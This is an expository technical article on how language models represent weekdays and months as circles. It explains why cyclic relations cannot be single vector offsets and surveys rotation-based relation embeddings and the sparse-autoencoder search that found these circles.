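# Circular representations of weekdays and months in language models, and the model of relations as translations

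## Background: word vectors, relations as offsets, and concepts as directions

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The relative positions of these vectors encode much of what the model has learned about the words. One influential idea is that a relation between words, such as that between a country and its capital, is the same step through the vector space for every pair. Another is that a concept is a direction in that space. The names of the weekdays and months are hard to fit to either idea because they repeat in a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some language models place them on circles.

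### How a word becomes a vector

The simplest scheme, of which word2vec is the best-known example, gives each word one fixed vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to train word2vec. Both start with arbitrary numbers and improve them by predicting words in ordinary text. The "continuous bag-of-words" version predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. The "Skip-gram" version uses one word to predict its neighbours, up to ten places away, and trains more on the nearer ones. Each wrong prediction changes the numbers slightly. The main training corpus, from Google News, had about six billion tokens.

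Nobody tells the method what any word means. But words that turn up in similar company end up with similar vectors, since similar vectors make similar guesses. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" both follow "see you on", and that sort of evidence adds up. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Length drops out.

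One vector per word is crude, of course. "Spring" gets the same numbers whether it means the season or the coil. Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, get round this by giving every occurrence of a word its own vector. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments, and looks up a starting vector for each, much as word2vec would. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a token's vector h after layer ℓ is

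h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where the last two terms stand for what the attention part and the MLP of that layer contribute. This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. A few layers in, the activation at "spring" can differ between a sentence about April and one about mattresses, because attention has brought in the words before it.

After the last layer, the model compares the final token's activation with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. When a model continues the text "Five days after Saturday is", the answer therefore has to be available at "is", the token after "Saturday", so information about both the day and the number five has to reach that token.

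### Relations as offsets

The idea that a relation is a step through space is forty years older than word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed it as a theory of how people reason. They borrowed a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how unlike the animals were. On their account, "a is to b as c is to d" holds when the step from a to b has the same length and direction as the step from c to d. With an allowance for the untidiness of real data:

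b − a ≈ d − c

The offset is the difference b − a. Adding it to c gives the ideal position for the answer, c + b − a. This point forms a parallelogram with a, b and c, which gives the "parallelogram model" its name.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested this on 35 students, who ranked four possible answers to each of thirty analogies. One was "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", with chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep as the options. Students ranked the animal nearest the ideal point (here the cow) first 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A further experiment tested a more specific prediction of the model, that choices depend only on the ideal point and the options, not on the wording of the analogy. For example, "gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" have nearly the same ideal point on Henley's map, so people given the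 same options should make the same choices. The results again supported the model.

Word vectors revived the idea of treating relations as offsets. In a famous example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A toy version with two numbers per word, one for royalty and one for femaleness, shows the arithmetic. Let "man" be (0, 0), "woman" (0, 1), "king" (1, 0) and "queen" (1, 1). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1), and adding it to "king" gives (1, 1), which is "queen". In a later word2vec paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

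Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers each, and the sum never lands exactly on a word. Mikolov and colleagues therefore used a scoring rule that has since become standard:

1. Compute the target x = c + b − a.
2. Strike the three query words a, b and c from the list of candidates.
3. Answer with the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine with x.

The test had 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as "big" to "biggest". An answer counted only if it was exactly the expected word, so synonyms were marked wrong. With skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers, the method answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly. These scores are high for a method whose training contained no analogies and which had to choose from a vocabulary of about 82,000 words.

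A correct answer does not prove that the offsets are equal, however, because the second step excludes c from the candidates. Offsets between related words are often short, so c + b − a may well be closer to c than to any other word. With c excluded, the rule tends to return c's nearest neighbour. If "queen" is the nearest neighbour of "king", the rule can return "queen" even when the two offsets point in rather different directions.

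The cosine also makes the test less strict, because it ignores length. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) argues that the cosine is the right measure if the direction of the offset encodes the relation and its exact length does not. The paper separates faults in the test from faults in the idea that relations are offsets, which critics of word analogies had often confused.

Some of the trouble does seem to lie with the idea of relations as offsets, or at least with how widely it applies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a rival method that builds word vectors from counts of which words occur near each other, scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a larger benchmark. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) collected people's judgements of how alike two word pairs are for ten types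 of relation, and found that the parallelogram model matched those judgements far better for some types than for others.

As Peterson and colleagues put it, the length and direction of the vector connecting two points fully describe the relation between them, so that one point is a translation of the other. A translation adds the same vector to every starting point, so applying "the capital of" to France and to China should mean moving the same distance in the same direction.

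### Concepts as directions

If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", it is tempting to treat that step as the direction of gender itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised a general form of this thought, the linear representation hypothesis. It has two parts. Each concept, or "feature" in the field's jargon, corresponds to one direction in activation space, and the distance an activation reaches along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. And an activation as a whole is a sparse sum of such directions:

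h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is its strength. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a compact version, f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of the matrix A are the directions and z(x) is a list of non-negative strengths with at most K entries above zero.

Sparsity lets a model store more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features stored along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, and the interference stays small if few of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition.

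The parallelogram falls out of the sum. Suppose the vectors are

- king = person + royal + male
- queen = person + royal + female
- man = person + male
- woman = person + female

Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" cancels the parts they share and leaves female − male, and subtracting "man" from "woman" leaves the same difference. Offsets should therefore be equal whenever concepts combine by addition and the relation always replaces the same concept with the same other concept. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accordingly treats the offset equations and the sparse sums as different but related formulations of one hypothesis.

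How much the hypothesis claims depends on who is stating it. In the strong version all features are directions, in the weak version only some are. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed feature was never one of the "some". Their remedy is to tie every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. (They have reason to be fussy: they counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.)

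The word "linear" is also ambiguous. A feature might need a plane or some other small flat subspace, where the hypothesis allows only a line, and still add to the other features in the ordinary way. Engels and colleagues call such a feature "linear" but not "one-dimensional", so they dispute only the first part of the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

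### Tools for looking at activations

Researchers cannot view a space of several thousand dimensions directly, so they usually reduce it with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average from a set of vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the vectors along two of these principal components gives a two-dimensional plot. Seven weekday vectors span at most six dimensions once centred, however many dimensions the original space has, so the plot loses less information than one might expect. However, PCA ranks directions by variance, and a model may make heavy use of a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

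A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a language model's activations, such as which month a sentence mentions. High accuracy means that the probe can extract this information from the activations, but the model's later layers may not use it.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to an activation, at a chosen strength, to push the model's output towards some behaviour. They often compute it by taking the average activation over examples with the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples without it. A steering vector computed this way is similar to a word offset, which is also a difference between two vectors.

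A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many dictionary vectors at once, so the method assumes the sparse-sum part of the hypothesis.

PCA, probes and SAEs describe activations. To learn whether a model relies on what they find, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation during a run and measuring the effect on the output. They can delete a component of the activation or replace it with one from another run. Suppose a model is given "two days after Monday", and a researcher replaces the part of the activation that seems to hold "Monday" with the corresponding part from a run on "two days after Friday". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, that part influences the answer, though the experiment doesn't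 show how the model calculates it. If the answer stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use that part, because it may hold a second copy of the day elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and argue that the literature often conflates the two. For example, the activations for the weekdays might lie on a perfect circle even if the model works out its answers without using the circle.

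### Arithmetic that wraps around

Calendar questions call for modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number of steps. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, five days after Saturday is 5 + 5 = 10. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, which is Thursday. This is written 10 mod 7 = 3. Months work the same way with twelve. If January = 0, four months after October is 9 + 4 = 13, and 13 mod 12 = 1, which is February.

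The relation "five days after" moves every day five places forward around the week. Such a move is called a cyclic shift, and repeating it enough times always leads back to the start. Applying "the day after" seven times to Monday gives Monday again, and applying "the month after" twelve times to January gives January again.

The relations that made the parallelogram model famous, such as "man" to "woman" or France to Paris, are single steps that aren't applied again to their own results. "The day after" can be applied to its own results indefinitely, and because there are only seven days, it returns to the starting day after seven steps. This raises the question of what happens to relations as offsets when the items form a cycle.

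## The geometric argument: why no single offset can mean "the next day"

Suppose that one vector v does take every day to the next, as the parallelogram model requires. Writing Mon for the vector of Monday, Tue for the vector of Tuesday and so on, the steps round the week are

- Tue = Mon + v
- Wed = Tue + v = Mon + 2v
- Thu = Wed + v = Mon + 3v, and so on up to
- Sun = Sat + v = Mon + 6v
- Mon = Sun + v = Mon + 7v

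Subtracting Mon from both sides of the last line leaves 7v = 0, so v = 0 and all seven days have the same vector. If the model represents different days with different vectors, then no single offset can mean "the next day".

The proof uses only addition and the fact that the week repeats, so it holds in any number of dimensions and for any arrangement of the days, even seven points scattered at random. The seven actual offsets, from Tue − Mon through Mon − Sun, sum to zero because each day is added once and subtracted once. The average next-day offset is therefore also zero.

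A single offset v cannot represent other cyclic shifts either. "Three days after" returns to its starting day after seven applications (three weeks later), and "four months after" returns to its starting month after three. "Six months after" returns after two, so 2v = 0.

Giving each day its own direction, at right angles to the other six, removes the circle but still gives no single offset for "the next day". The offsets Tue − Mon and Fri − Thu are perpendicular because they have no directions in common. Tue − Mon and Wed − Tue even point partly against each other, at 120°, because Tuesday has a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other. Under the standard scoring rule for "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to what?", the four days not named in the question all have a cosine of zero with the target, so they tie.

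The same problem arises if the offsets only have to share a direction. The seven offsets are then λ₁v, λ₂v, …, λ₇v, with every λ positive. They still have to add up to zero, and a sum of positive multiples of v is zero only if v is zero. In other words, there is no direction in the space along which every day lies further than the day before.

Allowing for noise does not save the offset either. Call the seven real offsets d₁ to d₇ and measure how far a fixed vector v misses each of them. Since the offsets add up to zero, the squared errors come to

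Σ‖dₖ − v‖² = Σ‖dₖ‖² + 7‖v‖²

which is smallest when v = 0. By this measure, the best fixed step for "the next day" is to stay where you are.

### A worked example: the week as a regular heptagon

In the idealised case, the seven days lie at equal intervals round a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and each following day 360°/7, or about 51.4°, further on. Tuesday is then at 51.4°, Wednesday at 102.9°, Thursday at 154.3°, Friday at 205.7°, Saturday at 257.1° and Sunday at 308.6°. Real models are less regular. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured gaps of between 44.3° and 59.8° from one day to the next in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

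Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.623, 0.782), so the offset from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.377, 0.782). All seven next-day offsets have the same length, 0.868, but each points 51.4° further round than the one before. The offset from Thursday to Friday is therefore turned 154.3° from the offset from Monday to Tuesday, and points in almost the opposite direction.

In the analogy "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to what?", Thursday is at (−0.901, 0.434), and adding the Monday-to-Tuesday offset gives (−1.278, 1.216). This point lies well outside the circle, at an angle of about 136°. The nearest day by angle is Thursday, but the scoring rule excludes it. The rule therefore returns Wednesday, which is 34° away, instead of the correct answer, Friday, which is 69° away.

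The table gives the result of adding this same offset to each of the other six days.

| Starting day | Angle of the sum | Day the rule returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 81° | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 109° | Thursday | Thursday |
| Thursday | 136° | Wednesday | Friday |
| Friday | 165° | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | 198° | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 0° | tie between Wednesday and Saturday | Monday |

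The Monday-to-Tuesday offset works when added to Tuesday. It differs from the Tuesday-to-Wednesday offset by only 51.4°, a cosine of 0.62, so the sum still lands nearer to Wednesday than to any other day. Someone who tried only neighbouring pairs might well conclude that "the next day" has an offset. From Wednesday, the sum moves only 6° past Wednesday, and the rule returns Thursday only because it excludes the words in the question. From Thursday, Friday and Saturday, the offset pushes backwards and the rule returns the day before. From Sunday, the sum points exactly at Monday, but the rule excludes Monday too. This exclusion makes sense for capitals and countries, where the answer is never one of the question words, but it can remove the correct answer when the words form a cycle.

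The rule therefore gets two of the six questions right, and by symmetry it does equally well with each of the other six offsets. It does about as well on the months, where the steps are smaller, at 30°. Adding the January-to-February offset gives the right answer for four of the eleven questions, those starting from February, March, April and November.

Even the two correct answers don't depend on the offset. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, proposed comparing the offset method with baselines that ignore the offset. One such baseline returns the day nearest to the starting day, excluding the words in the question and choosing at random if two days tie. From Tuesday, Monday is excluded, which leaves Wednesday. From Wednesday, Tuesday is excluded, which leaves Thursday. From Thursday, Friday and Saturday, the random choice is right half the time.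 The baseline therefore answers 3.5 of the six questions correctly on average, compared with two for the offset. Linzen also proposed running each analogy backwards, which should not affect accuracy if the offsets are consistent. That check would miss the problem here, because the days still form a heptagon when their order is reversed, so the score stays the same.

### What works instead, and three meanings of "translation"

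The operation that does move every day to the next is a rotation by 51.4° about the centre. As a matrix it is

R = [ 0.623  −0.782 ; 0.782  0.623 ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying Monday's (1, 0) by R gives (0.623, 0.782), which is Tuesday, and multiplying again gives Wednesday. For "three days after", the angle is 3 × 51.4° = 154.3°. Three days after Tuesday is therefore at 51.4° + 154.3° = 205.7°, which is Friday.

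Rotations also combine as calendar shifts do. Turning by two days and then by three is the same as turning by five, and turning the other way gives "the day before". Seven turns of 51.4° make a full circle, so R⁷ is the identity, which leaves every point in place, even though R itself moves points. Seven translations by v add up to 7v, which is zero only if v is zero.

The proof rules out a translation in activation space, where the model adds the same vector to every day, but not a translation of the angle. If a model stored each day as an angle, adding 51.4° and starting again at 360° would work for every day. In the plane, this addition is the rotation just described, which is a linear map because it multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix. So "the next day" can be linear in activation space even though it cannot be a translation there.

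If the circle's centre is not at the origin, the rotation becomes an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector. In practice, the circles are usually off-centre, and Gupta and colleagues found that the surrounding text shifts all seven days by the same vector, which moves the centre too. These shifts don't change the offsets between the days, so the proof still holds.

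A linear map that fits the seven pairs in the full activation space is no evidence of a circle, however. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, so every reordering of them has an affine map that produces it, including "the next day" and "the next day in alphabetical order". For the seven perpendicular directions, the map is a matrix that permutes the coordinates. A rotation that fits in two dimensions is much better evidence, because a two-dimensional affine map has six adjustable numbers and the seven pairs impose fourteen conditions.

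### How research on relation embeddings met the same problem

Researchers who build representations of relations, rather than look for them in language models, encountered this problem more than twenty years ago. They work with facts of the form (head, relation, tail), such as (Paris, capital of, France). A model learns a vector for each entity and, for each relation, an operation that maps the head's vector to the tail's. The choice of operation limits which relations the model can express.

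*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000; journal version 2001) represents each relation as a matrix. The first test was arithmetic modulo 10, with the digits 0 to 9 and the nine operations from −4 to +4 giving 90 facts. Paccanaro and Hinton first worked out a solution by hand, placing the digits 36° apart on a circle. Adding 3 to 4 then means rotating by 108°, from 144° to 252°, the position of 7. They then trained the method on 70 of the facts, using two-dimensional vectors and unrestricted 2 × 2 matrices. It got all 90 right, and the learned matrices were rotations combined with a constant stretch, though nothing in the set-up required rotations.

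On the learned circle, adding 1 turned a digit by −108° instead of 36°, so the digits were out of numerical order and neighbours were three apart. The rotations still added up consistently, since adding 2 turned a digit by 144°, which is twice −108° plus a full circle. A step of 102.9° or 154.3° per day would likewise represent the week as well as one of 51.4°. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports that word vectors for the months contain a second circle with a larger step.

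Paccanaro and Hinton also tried completing the facts with PCA, by choosing the answer closest to a flat subspace fitted to the known facts. PCA did very well on ordinary addition and badly on modular addition. This is probably because every fact in ordinary addition satisfies the same linear equation, start plus step minus answer equals zero, which fails in modular addition when the sum wraps round.

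A matrix for each relation requires as many numbers as the square of the embedding dimension. In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues replaced the matrix with a single vector in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. Their model, TransE, learns to make head + relation ≈ tail. Their main motive was to represent hierarchies, where the same downward translation can take each parent to its child, and they cited the word2vec offsets as a secondary motive. On a set of facts about a million entities from the public database Freebase, TransE ranked the correct entity among its top ten 34.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the best of the other models they tested on that set.

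Structured Embeddings, the competing model, gives each relation two matrices. Bordes and colleagues showed that it can reproduce any TransE model if it has one extra coordinate fixed at 1. It still performed worse than TransE, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of training it. The best argument for translations in general is that they are easy to learn and suit a great many relations, so a model that cannot represent a cycle may still be better overall.

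TransE has another geometric problem. Training keeps every entity vector at length 1, on the surface of a sphere, to stop the vectors from growing without limit. Adding a fixed vector to a point on a sphere nearly always moves it off the sphere, just as Thursday ended up outside the circle in the example above. Ebisu and Ichise (2017), in *TorusE*, kept the addition but replaced the space with a torus, where only the fractional part of each coordinate counts, so 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.2. If Monday is 0, Tuesday 1/7 and Sunday 6/7, adding 1/7 to Sunday gives 1, which is the same point as 0, or Monday. The equation 7v = 0 now has nonzero solutions. Adding on the torus translates the angle, although Ebisu and Ichise wanted to remove the length constraint and were not thinking about cycles.

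Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, made the rotation explicit. Their model treats each pair of coordinates as a complex number, which is a point in a plane, and a relation multiplies it by a complex number of length 1. That turns the point about the origin by an angle specific to the relation. They compared models by the patterns of relation that each can express, which the calendar illustrates well:

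- Symmetry: if July is six months after January, January is six months after July.
- Antisymmetry: if Tuesday is the day after Monday, Monday is not the day after Tuesday.
- Inversion: "the day before" undoes "the day after".
- Composition: "the day after", applied twice, is "two days after".

| Model | Operation | Symmetry | Antisymmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | adds a vector | no | yes | yes | yes |
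| DistMult | multiplies real vectors | yes | no | no | no |
| ComplEx | multiplies complex vectors | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RotatE | rotates | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In TransE, a symmetric relation r requires y = x + r and x = y + r, so 2r = 0 and r = 0. This is the same argument as for the week, applied to a cycle of length two. In RotatE, symmetry requires r × r = 1 in every coordinate, so each coordinate of r is 1 or −1, and multiplying by −1 is a half-turn. Inverse relations rotate by opposite angles, and the angle of a composed relation is the sum of the angles of its parts.

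Results from trained models support this. When Sun and colleagues trained RotatE on WordNet, a database of relations between words, all the angles for the symmetric relation "similar to" were 0° or 180°. They scored predictions by the average of one over the rank of the correct answer. On a version of WordNet rich in symmetric relations, RotatE scored 0.476 and TransE 0.226. On a Freebase set where composition matters most, the published scores were 0.338 for RotatE and 0.294 for TransE, but TransE reached 0.332 when they trained it with their own improved method. Modelling relations as translations seems to reduce accuracy only slightly unless repeating a relation has to lead back to the starting point.

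The table of patterns does not settle the case of the week, because none of the patterns tests for a cycle longer than two. "The day after" is antisymmetric, has an inverse and composes with itself, and the table says "yes" to TransE for all three. *Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Cai, 2019) accounts for longer cycles by treating relations as elements of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The "order" of an element is the number of times one must apply it to get back to the start. Symmetric relations have order two, "the next day" has order seven and "the next month" has order twelve. No translation except the zero vector has a finite order. Cai proved that RotatE can represent any finite group in which the sequence of operations makes no difference, which covers both the week and the year.

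Yang, Sha and Hong (2020), in *NagE*, went further and argued that any adequate system of relations must form a group, because it has to allow for inverses and composition. They also pointed out that the order in which relations are combined often matters. For example, a mother's father is not a father's mother, but RotatE's rotations cannot tell them apart. The calendar doesn't have this problem, because moving three days and then two is the same as moving two days and then three.

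A rotation can express "the day after" but not "later in the week than". If Wednesday is later in the week than Tuesday, and Tuesday is later than Monday, then Wednesday is later than Monday. For a relation like this, applying the operation twice must give the same result as applying it once, and only a rotation by zero degrees does that. Cai noted this problem for every model built on groups, and *Rot-Pro* (2021) adds projections to RotatE to deal with it.

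Rotations can also replace offsets in ordinary word vectors. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, tested this on the standard analogy categories, such as capitals and plurals. Orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections) found the right word 76.1% of the time on average, against 78.2% for translations and 79.8% for unrestricted linear maps. There were too few word pairs to fit the maps to them directly, so the method takes the average offset of a relation, adds it to 2,000 random words and finds the matrix that best reproduces the shift. For "the next day", the average offset over the whole week is zero, so the best matrix would be the identity, and the method would miss the rotation that takes each weekday to the next on a circle.

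### Could one offset hold for six of the seven pairs?

A defender of offsets might reply that one vector only needs to cover the six steps from Monday to Sunday, and that the model could memorise that Monday follows Sunday. The proof doesn't rule this out. If the days lie at equal intervals on a straight line, from Mon to Mon + 6v, six of the offsets equal v exactly and the seventh, from Sunday to Monday, is −6v.

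Longer shifts have more exceptions. "Three days after" works from Monday to Thursday and fails from Friday, Saturday and Sunday. A shift of s days fails for s of the seven starting days, so across shifts of one to six days, half of the 42 answers are wrong. A network could fix this by subtracting 7v whenever the sum runs past Sunday. This is a valid way to do modular arithmetic, but the relation is then an addition followed by a conditional correction rather than a single offset.

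Paccanaro and Hinton trained their method on the numbers 1 to 50 without wrapping round from 50 to 1. It arranged the numbers along a spiral and placed the sums 49 + 3, 48 + 4 and 50 + 2 at almost the same point, on the continuation of the spiral past 50. If days were stored this way, the day after Sunday would be an eighth point, separate from Monday.

The six-of-seven reply also depends on where Sunday lies in a model's representation, which researchers can measure. In any layout, the six offsets from Monday to Sunday add up to Sun − Mon, so the vector that fits them best is their average, (Sun − Mon)/6. This vector is as long as a real step only if Sunday lies about six steps from Monday. On the heptagon, Sunday is only one step from Monday, so the best vector is a sixth of a step long (0.145) and points from Monday back towards Sunday. In the circles that Engels and colleagues found in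 GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Sunday is also next to Monday.

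## Observation: circles found in activations and word vectors

Engels and colleagues posted their paper in May 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They were looking for any feature that needs more than one dimension, and found the weekdays and months among thousands of candidates. They acknowledge that a circle had already been found in a language model. The vectors that mark each token's position in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. But those vectors encode only position, whereas weekdays and months are concepts that the model has learned from text.

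### How the search worked

The search starts from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a model stores the days on a circle, two dictionary vectors and a constant shift can reproduce every point on it, but both vectors must be active nearly all the time, which the SAE's training discourages. With a larger dictionary, the SAE does better by spreading many vectors around the circle, each active only for nearby points. Engels and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. An SAE with two dictionary vectors used both for every point, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only some at a time.

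Neighbouring vectors on such a circle point in similar directions, which gives a way to find them:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the dictionary vectors and group similar ones into clusters.
2. Take one cluster. Run many activations through the SAE, set the strength of every dictionary vector outside the cluster to zero, and add up what remains. Skip any token for which no vector in the cluster is active.
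3. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions and look for shapes, either by eye or with a numerical test.

Days on opposite sides of the circle are not similar. On the ideal heptagon, Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday have one of −0.90, so the clustering has to connect them through chains of neighbours. For the open-weight model Mistral 7B, the researchers linked each dictionary vector to its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. Monday and Thursday can then end up together by way of Tuesday and Wednesday. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference, but too low a threshold merged everything into one cluster, and too high a threshold left every vector alone. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into a preset number of groups, here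 1,000.

The second step makes the circle visible. A PCA of the raw activations can easily miss it, because the activation at "Tuesday" also contains information about the rest of the sentence, which may vary far more than the day does. On artificial ten-dimensional data containing two circles in separate planes, the procedure recovered both almost exactly.

### What turned up in GPT-2 and Mistral

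Engels and colleagues found circular arrangements of the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order, in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 25,000 dictionary vectors. They found circular arrangements of the weekdays and months again in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using an SAE with 65,536 vectors that they had trained on over a billion tokens.

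The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component is a kind of intensity, and points with higher intensity lie further from the centre of the circle. The shape is therefore closer to a cone, which looks like a circle when viewed along the first component.

Mistral's circles include some words that are neither days nor months. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January. These words are good evidence that position on the circle reflects time, because "weekend" would be unlikely to fall between the right two days if the circle only kept the seven day names apart.

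The plots show SAE reconstructions, but two checks make it unlikely that the SAE introduced the circular shape. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's original activations for questions like "Two days from Monday is" onto the plane found in the search, and the days again formed a circle. PCA without an SAE also showed circles at the day and month names in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, though only in some layers.

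The search found few clear examples of multi-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters by hand, and about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 in Mistral. Apart from the weekdays and months, no Mistral cluster was both obviously interesting and clearly multi-dimensional. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether this kind of clustering misses them.

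Later work suggests that the clustering is at least partly responsible. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that SAEs tend to break curved shapes into fragments. Some dictionary vectors respond only to a small stretch of the curve, while others overlap and duplicate each other, and cosine similarity alone may not group together the vectors that belong to one curve. The researchers instead grouped vectors that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and recovered both known shapes and new ones. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they plotted a weekday cycle alongside curved arrangements of colours, ages and temperatures.

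The size of the dictionary also affects how finely an SAE divides the week. A GPT-2 SAE with 768 vectors has a single vector for all seven days. One with 98,304 vectors has ten vectors for days. Three of them respond to every day, and the other seven respond to one day each.

### Does the feature really need two dimensions?

A circle in a plot could still be two ordinary one-dimensional features plotted against each other. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues defined what it means for a feature to be irreducible. A feature f with several dimensions is reducible if we can rotate and shift it, then split its coordinates into two groups, a and b, so that its distribution p meets either of two conditions.

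It is separable if the two groups are independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Latitude and longitude are roughly like this. Every place has both, but one is little help in predicting the other, so they are better described as two features.

It is a mixture if some fraction w of the points has b fixed at zero, and the others lie elsewhere:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

Here δ(b) puts all the weight at b = 0, and the two parts do not overlap. An example is a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction. Only one direction is active at a time, so treating them as separate features loses nothing.

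Real activations never satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. It is zero when the coordinates are independent, so a high index means the feature is hard to separate into independent coordinates. The two-dimensional test covered 1,000 angles, with probabilities estimated on a 40-by-40 grid. A circle scores high at every angle because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible heights.

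The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a line (or, in more dimensions, a flat subspace):

M_ε(f) = max over v, c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The vector v sets the direction of the band, and c sets its position. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1, which makes the band's half-width a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. A high index suggests a mixture.

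For points spread evenly round a circle, this index is about 22%, since the best band cuts off a thin slice at the edge. For seven equally common days at the corners of a regular heptagon, it is 2/7, or about 29%, because a line can pass through two of them. Under a strict reading of the definition, these seven points are a mixture, since two lie on the line and five lie off it. The weekdays are therefore irreducible only by degree, and the case would be stronger if a model also used the parts of the circle between the days. Engels and colleagues looked for this with phrases such as "very late on Monday", but later work has disputed the experiment.

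They scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by averaging each index over several pairs of principal components and multiplying S by (1 − M). The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. These ranks are high, but the test does not single out circles, since clusters for the word "such" and the letter "B" also ranked near the top and had no obvious meaning. The ranking also depends on how one combines the two indices. Under a rule based on the worse of a cluster's two rankings, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. The indices are more useful for choosing which clusters to examine than for proving that any one of them is irreducible.

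### The same circles without an SAE

The months also form a circle in simple word vectors, so neither a transformer nor an SAE is needed to produce one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found this circle in word2vec-style word vectors they trained on Wikipedia. They trace it to how often the months occur near each other in text.

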